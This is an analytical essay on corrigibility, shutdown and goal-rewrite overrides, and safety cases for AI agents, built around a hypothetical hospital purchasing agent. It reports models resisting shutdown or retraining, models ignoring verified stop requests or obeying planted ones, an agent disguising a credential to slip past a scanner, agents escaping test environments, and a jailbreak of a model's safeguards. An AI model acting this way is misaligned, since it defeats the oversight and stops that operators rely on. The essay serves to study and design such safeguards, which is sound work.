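Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. His agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. It would prefer the cheaper of two purchasing plans that both run until midnight, but have no preference between running until midnight and stopping at noon. It would still have no preference if the midnight plan were slightly improved, whereas an agent that regarded the two as exactly equal would then prefer midnight. Thornley's agent therefore has no reason to make an early stop less likely.

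Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to behave this way on grids where they collect coins and can lengthen the game. They measured two things, as Thorstad explains. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of game length:

−Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that always picks the longer one scores 0, and one that picks each half the time scores 1. *Usefulness* compares the coins collected in a game with the most an agent could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

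Thorstad argues that agents must give up a lot for this kind of safety. Suppose an agent can collect many more coins by extending a game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent extends the game every time, while a perfectly neutral one does so only half the time, however many coins it misses. Both can get full marks for usefulness, because the measure compares only games of equal length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

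The proposal gets the agent to accept being stopped, but not being rewritten. If somebody changes the hospital agent's goal at noon and lets it run until midnight, its day is as long as it would have been without the change, so the agent can still prefer the version of that day in which it keeps its old goal.

### Putting the stop command first

Designers could also give the agent a reward for obeying a stop command. Benavoli and colleagues show why a finite reward fails. If obeying is worth 100 points and each purchasing task is worth 30, the agent gains more by stopping when three tasks are left, but with four left it would gain 120 points by carrying on. A larger reward only raises the number of remaining tasks at which the agent starts to disobey. An infinite reward would outweigh every other consideration, leaving the agent unable to tell a good purchase from a bad one.

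One proposed solution is *lexical priority*, in which the agent first compares options by whether they comply with the command and considers the value of its task only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh a stop command. When nobody has ordered a stop, staying on counts as compliance, so the agent has no reason to switch itself off.

The agent may not learn this ordering from examples of human choices. If the examples omit whether the person had ordered a stop, the agent will learn to prefer whichever state, on or off, people chose more often. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the ordering into the agent and using examples only to teach it the value of tasks. They leave the implementation to future work.

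Strict priorities work badly for vague rules. Benavoli and colleagues observe that an agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive at all, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. A stop command is much clearer, and its consequences are easier to manage, provided the surrounding system can reach a safe state, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), also ranks the agent's values in a fixed order. He adds a penalty tied to whether the agent's off switch still works, so if the agent waits and a person orders it off, it shuts down. *The Oversight Game* notes that his guarantees do not require the agent to be uncertain about human preferences.

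Benavoli and colleagues describe lexical priority only for stop commands. A designer could give the same priority to commands that change the agent's goal, but an intruder who forged one could use the agent to buy whatever he liked with the hospitals' money, whereas a forged stop command would let him interrupt their purchasing.

#### Goals that accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* addresses rewrites more directly, with a method that turns an existing goal into one that gives the agent no reason to avoid an update. Roughly, the agent predicts the reward it would earn if it could block the update without penalty, and it receives that predicted reward when it accepts the update, so it loses nothing by accepting.

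The method covers both stopping and rewriting an agent, and an extension applies it to new agents that the original agent creates. Unlike the off-switch game, it does not require an agent that already serves human goals. Tests on simple grids support the method, but a language model with supplier accounts and months of notes is a much more complex case.

### A settled goal and the power to revoke it

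Clark's paper, a preprint by a single author from August 2026, examines an agent that regards its goal as settled. He argues that any standing power to revoke the goal lowers the agent's expectation of achieving it. If X is what the agent expects to achieve when nobody intervenes, v is the probability of an intervention and L is the average loss when one happens, then the agent expects

X − vL

Suppose an agent expects a value of 100 without intervention (X), the chance of intervention is 5% (v), and an intervention would reduce that value by 40 (L). Its expected value is then 98, so it could gain up to 2 by making an intervention less likely. Clark's "veto" includes the power to modify a goal as well as to suspend or end it, so the argument applies to both rewrites and stops.

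The argument assumes that the agent ranks all outcomes consistently and maximizes what it expects to achieve. It also assumes that the agent's goal takes time to achieve and must stay unchanged until then, and that achieving it does not itself require humans to exist and do well. Finally, it assumes that people's power to intervene varies independently of everything else they supply, such as electricity and repairs.

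The most demanding assumption is that the agent believes oversight will neither clarify its goal nor catch its mistakes. A hospital agent that had once confused boxes of heparin with vials might expect pharmacists to catch its next error. It would then have a reason to preserve their power to intervene, even if it were certain of its goal.

An incentive to reduce oversight may also be too weak to act on. Clark calculates the gain from an attempt as

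R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

where q is the chance of success, Δ the expected loss that success would avoid, c the cost of trying and p the chance of provoking an intervention. The loss from that intervention is d′, and d is the ordinary expected loss, here 2. Suppose an attempt to influence the pharmacists would succeed half the time, avoid a loss of 1, and cost 0.1. If a provoked intervention costs the agent 40, the attempt pays only when the chance of provoking one is below about 1%.

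Clark extends the argument to agents that care about human welfare. Such an agent would have no reason to harm the hospitals' patients, but it might still try to influence the few people who oversee it or make itself too useful to switch off. This conclusion depends on what welfare includes. If people are worse off whenever they lose control over the systems that govern them, such an agent has a reason not to interfere with that control.

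Clark acknowledges that the basic claim follows almost automatically from its assumptions. How much it matters depends on how many real agents treat their goals as settled, and Clark conjectures that most do by default. Paul Christiano has argued the opposite, that an agent trained to accept correction may help people keep it correctable. Clark accepts that no result settles the dispute, and he leaves open whether his argument applies to systems that developers continually retrain.

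### Evidence from tests

Schlatter and colleagues found that some of the 13 models they tested resisted shutdown, and that the wording of the instructions strongly affected how often they did so. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues reported that a language model sometimes acted to protect its existing values from retraining. A later comparison found similar behavior in five of 25 models.

Rates are lower in more ordinary situations. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents in realistic workplace scenarios that contained no harmful requests. Agents took risky actions, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data, in 20.9% of all cases. The rate was 15.8% in scenarios designed to give the agent a motive to resist shutdown and 26.0% in those designed to tempt it into taking shortcuts. The 15.8% measures risky behavior under a threat of shutdown, not refusal to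 stop. A language model wrote the scenarios and another judged the results, though people checked some of the judgments.

The most recent evidence is from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote. *ShutdownMod* inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents partway through programming tasks and tested how a model responded. The model could check a digital signature to see whether its authorized operator had sent the request. Seven models faced six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials.

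The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming problems, 3.6% on another, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' work. The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check. In a separate experiment, they hid stop requests in files and query results that the models read. Obeying these requests was a mistake, because they did not come from anyone with authority. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

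| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without signature check | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

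Without a way to check who is asking, models tend either to ignore genuine requests or to obey false ones. Gemini nearly always stopped when it should have, but it usually also stopped when a request was planted in a data file. A dishonest wholesaler could stop a hospital agent with this weakness by planting a request on a product page. Claude Fable 5 ignored almost every planted request, but also 23% of the genuine ones it could not verify. With the signature check, it obeyed every genuine request in this test set.

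In the recordings of developers' work, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. One model, warned that it had used 95% of its budget and then ordered to stop, replied that it needed to work faster. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason models gave was that the request looked suspicious, but few of the models that gave this reason had used the signature check.

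#### What artificial tests cannot show

Tests like these record what a model does but cannot establish why. A model may keep working to preserve itself, or because it has inferred that its user wants the task finished. Thorstad reports that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by making Schlatter and colleagues' instructions clearer, which suggests that confusion explained much of it. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's own explanation does not establish why it acted either.

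A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges had more trouble identifying tests built from real developers' conversations than those built from standard programming problems. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1, an older model, either that its situation was real or that it was a simulation. The model took risky actions in 21.25% of the "real" cases and 18.75% of the "simulated" ones, a small difference that may not apply to newer models.

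Experiments that find low rates of resistance still leave important possibilities untested. Biyani and colleagues studied responses to a request that had already arrived, so their results do not show whether an agent would try to prevent one. Thorstad points out that Schlatter and colleagues gave their models a harmless task, which provides little evidence about cases where continuing the task would be catastrophic. An agent that avoided correction by gaining influence over its overseers could pass every test of this kind.

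The evidence on rewrites is much weaker. The models that kept their old goal in Menon and colleagues' simulated investment fund may simply have missed the edit to their prompt. Retraining experiments come closer to testing resistance to a rewrite, but they do not show whether a hospital agent would apply a new purchasing goal to its notes, sub-agents and unfinished orders.

### What developers ask of their models

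Anthropic's 2026 constitution asks Claude to accept being stopped or rewritten. Claude may object openly and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage its work or copy itself elsewhere to prevent its legitimate principals from shutting it down, adjusting it or retraining it. Anthropic wants this commitment to hold even if Claude's reasoning leads it to disagree. The company gives safety a very high priority but asks Claude to weigh its priorities as a whole, which is looser than the strict ordering Benavoli and colleagues recommend.

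The constitution also covers correction by people without legitimate authority, such as thieves who have stolen Claude's weights or employees who bypass Anthropic's official procedures. Claude should then withdraw its help and become passive, but Anthropic still asks that it generally not deceive these people, sabotage their work, escape, or resist shutdown or retraining. If a thief ordered the hospital agent to buy opioids, the agent should not cooperate, but it should also not actively resist being retrained by the thief.

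A drawback of this rule is that retraining might eventually produce a model that does cooperate. The alternative is a model that resists whenever it judges its controllers illegitimate. Such a model might resist its rightful operator if its values were flawed or an attacker had deceived it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 edition, prohibits models from pursuing self-preservation or shutdown avoidance as goals of their own. It also requires an agent working independently to have a time limit, after which the agent stops unless somebody renews its permission. The Spec gives less guidance on how a model should respond to retraining. It deals with unauthorized parties mainly by specifying which instructions carry authority. Text in a web page, file or tool result has no authority by default, so a model that followed the rules would ignore a stop request planted there.

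Both companies' rules are harder to apply when an intruder edits the hospital agent's system prompt, because the model may not be able to tell the hijack from a legitimate override. A signature check like the one Biyani and colleagues used would help if the program required it for every goal change as well as every stop. But a valid signature proves only that the sender has the right key, and someone can have the key without being entitled to change the agent's goals.

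## The safety case for emergency overrides

Whoever holds the right key can stop the hospital agent, and may be able to rewrite its goals. Nobody has time during an emergency to argue whether using that power is justified, so the hospital group has to decide beforehand and write down its reasons so others can check them. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a document called a safety case.

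### How a safety case is built

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The definition in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that evidence must support the argument. The context matters because a safety case for an agent that orders medicines does not cover one that prescribes them. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

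A safety case consists of claims, evidence and assumptions. The hospital group might claim that its staff can halt every part of the agent within ten minutes, and offer the records of twelve drills as evidence. It would be assuming that an engineer answers the phone at night. If all twelve drills took place on weekday afternoons, they are weak evidence that staff could halt the agent at 3 a.m., and a reviewer can spot this gap only if the assumption is written down. Safety case writers break a broad claim into narrower ones until they can test each one.

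In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research outline what a safety case for an AI agent could look like. They argue that a hypothetical agent inside an AI company would not leak sensitive data. Their main evidence is a test in which a red team, a group playing the attacker, builds models that try to leak it. The argument depends on whether the red team tried hard enough, whether the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test, and whether the developer extrapolates cautiously from the results.

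Developers have begun to adopt the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover training, not the deployment of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They include written dissents, approval by senior leaders, the ability to pause a run and return to an earlier version, and an account of the remaining risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the list a large improvement but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

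A safety case for an emergency override has to show that it is safe to let somebody interrupt a system, whereas OpenAI argues in its documents that it is safe to run one. The case for a stop must show that serious harm is possible, that people can detect it in time, that the stop works, that stopping does less harm than continuing, and that nobody will misuse the power to stop the system.

### The evidence for each claim

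#### Serious harm is possible

Almost any agent could conceivably do harm, so this claim needs evidence about what the agent can access and how similar agents have behaved. The hospital group can list the agent's supplier keys, its spending limit and the drugs that would run out first if it failed.

Evidence about older models may not apply to newer ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model that kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. A scanner blocked the model when it tried to use a login credential to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when its program ran, so the scanner never received the whole credential.

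Mowshowitz argues that developers should count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. A hospital group that recorded only actual harm would underestimate the danger whenever safeguards or luck had prevented an accident.

#### People can detect it in time

The alarm, the decision and the stop itself together have to take less time than the harm does:

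t(detect) + t(decide) + t(stop) < t(harm)

Here t(harm) is the time from the first sign of trouble until the damage becomes irreversible. For the hospital agent, that might be the two hours before a wholesaler's truck leaves the warehouse.

OpenAI tested its newer monitors on recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack, when it already knew what had happened. A different kind of failure might produce weaker signs or develop much faster.

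A safety case also needs the monitor's rates of missed faults and false alarms. OpenAI accepts false alarms from the first layer of its system so that it misses less, and more thorough reviewers then examine what the layer flags. OpenAI also rechecks a random 5% of the activity that this layer passes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. This sample can be used to estimate the misses. For example, if the recheck finds two real problems, the layer probably missed about 40 in all. Frontier training runs skip the first layer and go straight to closer review, so the sample provides no estimate for them.

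#### The stop works

In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. The breach was detected quickly enough, but staff had no clear trigger for stopping the run when the automatic stop failed.

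OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs (OpenAI, *Control Room*). Each job has an ID number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Within 35 seconds of an order to stop, the job can no longer get output from any model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the check does not depend on the job's own code, which researchers change often. If Control Room goes down, every request fails, a design known as "fail-closed".

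The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor gives the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's ordinary software may also keep running without the model. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how often false alarms have stopped jobs.

A few successful drills are only weak evidence that a stop is reliable. If a stop fails with probability f each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that f is below 1 in 10, the hospital group needs 29 successful drills without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. To be equally confident that f is below 1 in 100, it needs 299. The drills also have to resemble real emergencies. Some should take place at night, and some should use an agent that red-teamers have instructed to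 evade the stop, as in the UK institute's sketch.

#### Stopping does less harm than continuing

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September breach. A research company can absorb such a delay, but a hospital group that lost its purchasing agent for that long would need staff who could do the agent's work. The best evidence that staff can do it is an exercise in which they order by hand for several days while the agent is off.

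A fail-closed design likewise suits a laboratory better than a hospital. If the hospital agent needed permission from a central service at every step, a crash of that service would halt purchasing for all six hospitals. The safety case should count those accidental stops along with the deliberate ones.

#### Nobody will misuse the power

This claim concerns people and institutions, so no test of the agent can establish it. A clean record is weak evidence, since someone may hold a power honestly for years before having a reason to abuse it. The hospital group would make a stronger case by showing that misuse is difficult and likely to be detected. For example, it could notify all six hospitals of every stop and require a second person to confirm any stop longer than an hour.

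Records help only if the person who used the power cannot edit them. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts of its agents' activity in write-once storage, so nobody can change them later. The hospital group could store its log of overrides the same way, including the evidence for each decision.

### When an alarm justifies a stop

A safety case can justify having a stop mechanism without settling whether to use it when a particular alarm goes off. A simple rule for that decision is to stop when

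p × q × L > C

Here p is the probability that the alarm is true, q is the probability that the stop works, L is the loss that a working stop would prevent, and C is the loss that stopping causes. A stop prevents L only if the alarm is true and the stop works, so p and q multiply L. C occurs even when the alarm is false.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a serious fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 sessions. The monitor detects 90% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are faulty and cause 90 alarms, while 99,900 are healthy and cause 999. The probability that an alarm is true is therefore

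p = 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 0.083

or about 8%. If the stop works nine times in ten and would prevent a loss of $1 million, stopping is worth up to about $74,000.

A stop that costs $60,000 still passes the test even though more than nine out of ten alarms are false. Stopping after all 1,089 alarms would cost about $65 million and prevent losses of about $81 million. Staff who saw only a series of false alarms might conclude that the monitor was useless and begin to ignore it.

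The answer depends heavily on how common faults are, and for a new agent nobody knows this with much precision.

| Share of sessions with a fault | Probability that an alarm is true | Highest cost at which a stop is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | $8,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | $74,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | $429,000 |

Reducing false alarms improves the evidence far more than catching a few more faults does. In the original example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would increase p only from 8.3% to 9.0%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 47%.

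The rule compares a stop with doing nothing, but the hospital group usually has several kinds of stop available. It should pick the one with the largest p × q × L − C. Suppose a full shutdown costs $60,000 and prevents the whole $1 million loss, for a net benefit of about $14,000. Holding every new order for a pharmacist's approval prevents only half the loss, but it costs just $1,000 in staff time, so its net benefit is about $36,000. The pharmacist can also use the delay to investigate, and she releases the orders if she finds the alarm false. If she finds it true, p rises to nearly 1 and a full shutdown becomes easy to justify.

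The rule works poorly when the possible loss is very large. If L is $10 billion, the rule allows a stop costing up to $90,000 even when the chance that the alarm is true is 1 in 100,000. Anyone who wanted to stop an agent could justify it by naming a big enough catastrophe, so the safety case needs evidence for the size of the loss and the reliability of the alarm before an emergency begins.

The person applying the rule may also leave out other people's losses. A developer that suspends a model loses some revenue, while its customers lose whatever depended on the model. C has to include both losses. Some harms are hard to quantify, so the hospital group might add a fixed limit, such as never letting a ward's heparin supply fall below one day's worth.

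### Why backup stops help less than expected

A second stop mechanism should make a failure less likely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this strategy as layered protection, in which other safeguards prevent or limit the harm if one fails. An extra layer adds more protection if the layers fail for separate reasons.

Suppose each of two stops fails once in every ten attempts. If their failures are independent, both fail together in

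0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or one attempt in a hundred. Now suppose that a tenth of each stop's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as an outage of the login system that engineers need for either one. That shared cause accounts for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of all attempts. The remaining failures, 0.09 for each stop, are still independent, so the probability that both stops fail is

0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0181

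Both stops therefore fail together about 1.8 times in a hundred, nearly twice the rate given by the simple calculation. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, after the Greek letter they use for the fraction of failures that the two stops share.

Adding a third stop of the same kind hardly helps. If the stops failed independently, all three would fail together once in a thousand attempts, but because they share a cause of failure, they still do so about 1.1 times in a hundred. The hospital group would gain more by removing the shared cause, for instance by letting a pharmacist freeze the supplier accounts by telephone, without the login system.

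These figures apply only if failures are accidental. An agent that tries to avoid being stopped, or an intruder who controls it, can attack both stops at once. If the agent has an administrator's password that works on both, the second stop adds almost no protection. Evidence from accidental failures therefore cannot show how well a set of stops would work against an agent that resists.

### Whether the case extends to rewrites

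A good safety case for stopping the hospital agent does not justify rewriting its goals. The evidence that serious harm is possible and that people can detect it may support both actions, but the other three claims need new evidence to justify rewriting the goals.

A stop is meant to bring the agent to a safe state that staff can prepare and test in advance. The preparations are much the same whether the agent has confused boxes with vials or fallen under a wholesaler's control. An emergency rewrite of the agent's goal leaves an untested agent spending the hospitals' money. Showing that the rewrite works means showing how the agent behaves under its new goal, including in situations that the people who wrote the goal did not foresee.

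False alarms also do more harm when they trigger a goal rewrite than when they trigger a stop. In the example above, about 92% of alarms come from healthy sessions. Stopping a healthy session only delays purchasing, while rewriting its goal replaces a working goal with an untried one.

Suppose a full stop costs $60,000, a rewrite costs $5,000 because purchasing continues, and both are equally likely to end the fault. The rewrite is $55,000 cheaper, but a 5.5% chance that the new goal itself causes a $1 million loss would cancel that saving. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 5.5%, the hospital group would need 53 trial sessions without such a loss, which it cannot run in the middle of an emergency.

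Misuse is a greater danger as well, since whoever abuses a rewrite can direct the hospitals' purchasing instead of merely interrupting it.

When its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI paused internal access before working on fixes. It then built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The replays were an imperfect test, since the model did not always repeat its earlier behavior, but OpenAI could run them only because the model was not in use.

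#### When a rewrite could be better

Rewriting an agent's goal could be better than halting it when a halt would endanger people. For example, an agent that assigns ambulances across a region might begin to favor short trips over urgent ones. If dispatchers can no longer handle the calls by hand, people could die within minutes of the agent being switched off. Changing its goal to "send the nearest free ambulance to the most urgent call" might be much safer. Halting the hospital's purchasing agent could be similarly dangerous during a flu epidemic, with half the pharmacy staff ill.

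That argument holds only if a partial stop, such as having a dispatcher confirm each assignment, would not be enough. The operator should also write the replacement goal before any emergency. It can be a simple fallback that the operator tests in the 53 or more trials that an emergency would not allow, and sets to expire after a few hours. Switching to it would then resemble a stop, because the agent would move to a state that people have already examined. The fallback needs its own safety case, which would not cover a goal that someone made up during the emergency.

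If the fault lies in the learned goal, however, a new instruction may not correct it, and only a stop would prevent further harm.

### Objections

#### False reassurance

A safety case can persuade people that a system is safe when it is not. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the plane, largely because they assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long service record was safe.

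Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that if the law required kill switches, companies might meet the government's requirements and go no further, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety".

Safety cases are less likely to mislead when they are read by people who want to find mistakes. In November 2026 OpenAI engaged four outside assessors to complement its own safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement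 falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. None of the claims Apollo will test concerns whether people would misuse a power to stop the models.

#### A new target for attackers

An attacker can also use any means of stopping an agent. Reason describes a 2010 proposal for an American "internet kill switch", which its sponsors abandoned partly because critics feared it would create a single point of failure. A fail-closed system has this weakness because an attacker who disables it stops everything that depends on it.

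The risk is a reason to limit what each stop can do. If every hospital has a separate key that halts only its own orders, a thief who steals one key cannot stop all six. Separate keys reduce the danger but don't remove it, so the safety case should include the expected harm from malicious stops in C.

#### Harm to dependent services

Stopping an agent may harm people who rely on it and had no part in the decision. One remedy, which Perez proposes, is to require a fallback for any service that matters. But a fallback costs money every day and brings a visible benefit only in an emergency, so organizations tend to let it decay. Staff who no longer order medicines by hand will forget how. If the hospital group cannot maintain a fallback, it should give the agent less to do, because otherwise the harm from stopping it will grow until no realistic alarm can justify a stop.

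#### A possible wrong to the agent

The philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleague Toni Sims raised a different concern in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025). Constraining, monitoring, altering or shutting down an AI system might wrong it if it turns out to have morally significant interests, just as similar treatment of a human would raise serious ethical questions. They conclude that safety and welfare are in moderately strong tension and that the problem deserves more study.

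Nobody has shown that present agents have such interests, while the patients certainly do. That justifies giving patients priority, but an override might still harm the agent. A better reply to the welfare concern is that an override can be designed to do little harm even if the agent does have interests. An agent that is paused can continue later if its weights and notes are kept, but not if they are deleted. A rewrite is harder to defend on these grounds because it changes what the agent cares about, and restarting the agent does not restore its old goal. The welfare concern is therefore a further reason to prefer stops to rewrites, though it does not rule out either in a grave emergency.

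### The conditions of a justified emergency override

Five conditions follow from these arguments. They apply to both kinds of override, although a rewrite will meet them much less often.

An override is *necessary* only if there is good evidence of serious harm and the normal process would be too slow to prevent it. If the hospital agent has begun to pay slightly too much for bandages, an override isn't necessary, because the harm is minor and the pharmacy department can discuss it on Monday.

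An emergency override is *proportionate* if the harm it can be expected to prevent (p × q × L) exceeds the harm it causes to everyone affected (C), with both estimated honestly.

The decision-maker should use the *least intrusive* measure that would work. In the example, holding orders was better than a full shutdown because it avoided most of the cost. Rewriting the agent's goals will seldom qualify, since some form of stop is usually available.

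The override should be reversible, because most alarms may be false. Operators should save the agent's weights, notes and unfinished tasks before changing anything, and set a time at which the override ends unless somebody renews it. Even then, the agent should not restart automatically while the fault remains.

Finally, someone other than the person who ordered the override should *review* it afterward. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that covers part of this step for organizations that train and test advanced agents. It advises them to preserve what investigators will need, and to check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

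The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge a real override by these conditions. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model after someone demonstrated a way around its safeguards. Perez reports that the government disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot estimate p or L, so they cannot tell whether the order was necessary or proportionate.

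The order was not the least intrusive measure in its effects, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and so withdrew the model from everyone. A filter that blocked the demonstrated method was a narrower remedy, but Anthropic had to train it first and did not restore worldwide access until July 1. The override was reversible, and the company reopened access in stages. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

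The hospital group can write such a review into its rules. Within a week of any stop, a pharmacist and an engineer who had no part in the decision would examine the alarm, the orders affected and the disruption to the wards. They would also record whether the alarm was true, so that after a few dozen stops the group could replace its guesses about p and C with figures from its own records.

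## Who may order an emergency override under current law

The hospital group can halt its own agent at any time because it controls the program and the supplier accounts. A government needs legal authority to halt the same agent, and the law granting it should specify who may order the override, what evidence they need, who can contest the order, and when the agent may run again.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

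The United States has no federal statute on stopping AI systems, and state AI laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, recognizes the dangers of advanced models and agents but does not say who may halt one. Its section on new models states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require licenses for two models already in use.

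### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect potentially dangerous requests and divert them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

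Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report and acted on it.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's employees. The company had about 90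 minutes to comply, the law firm Spencer Fane reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

The letter did not restrict Americans' use of the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A hospital group whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost the model that Friday evening, even if all its pharmacists were American and its agent had done nothing wrong. The group could have switched to one of Anthropic's older models, which remained available.

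#### The disputed evidence

The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws, and said this had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

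*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's account, given by former White House AI czar David Sacks. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the order was a last resort. Anthropic does not mention such a request in its statements on the order.

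Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

The tests come from the company that the order hurt most, and they address only part of the government's concern. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using the hacking ability of Mythos 5, so officials could reasonably worry about what else a bypass might expose. Anthropic replied that this technique had exposed none of that greater ability and that no tester had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior.

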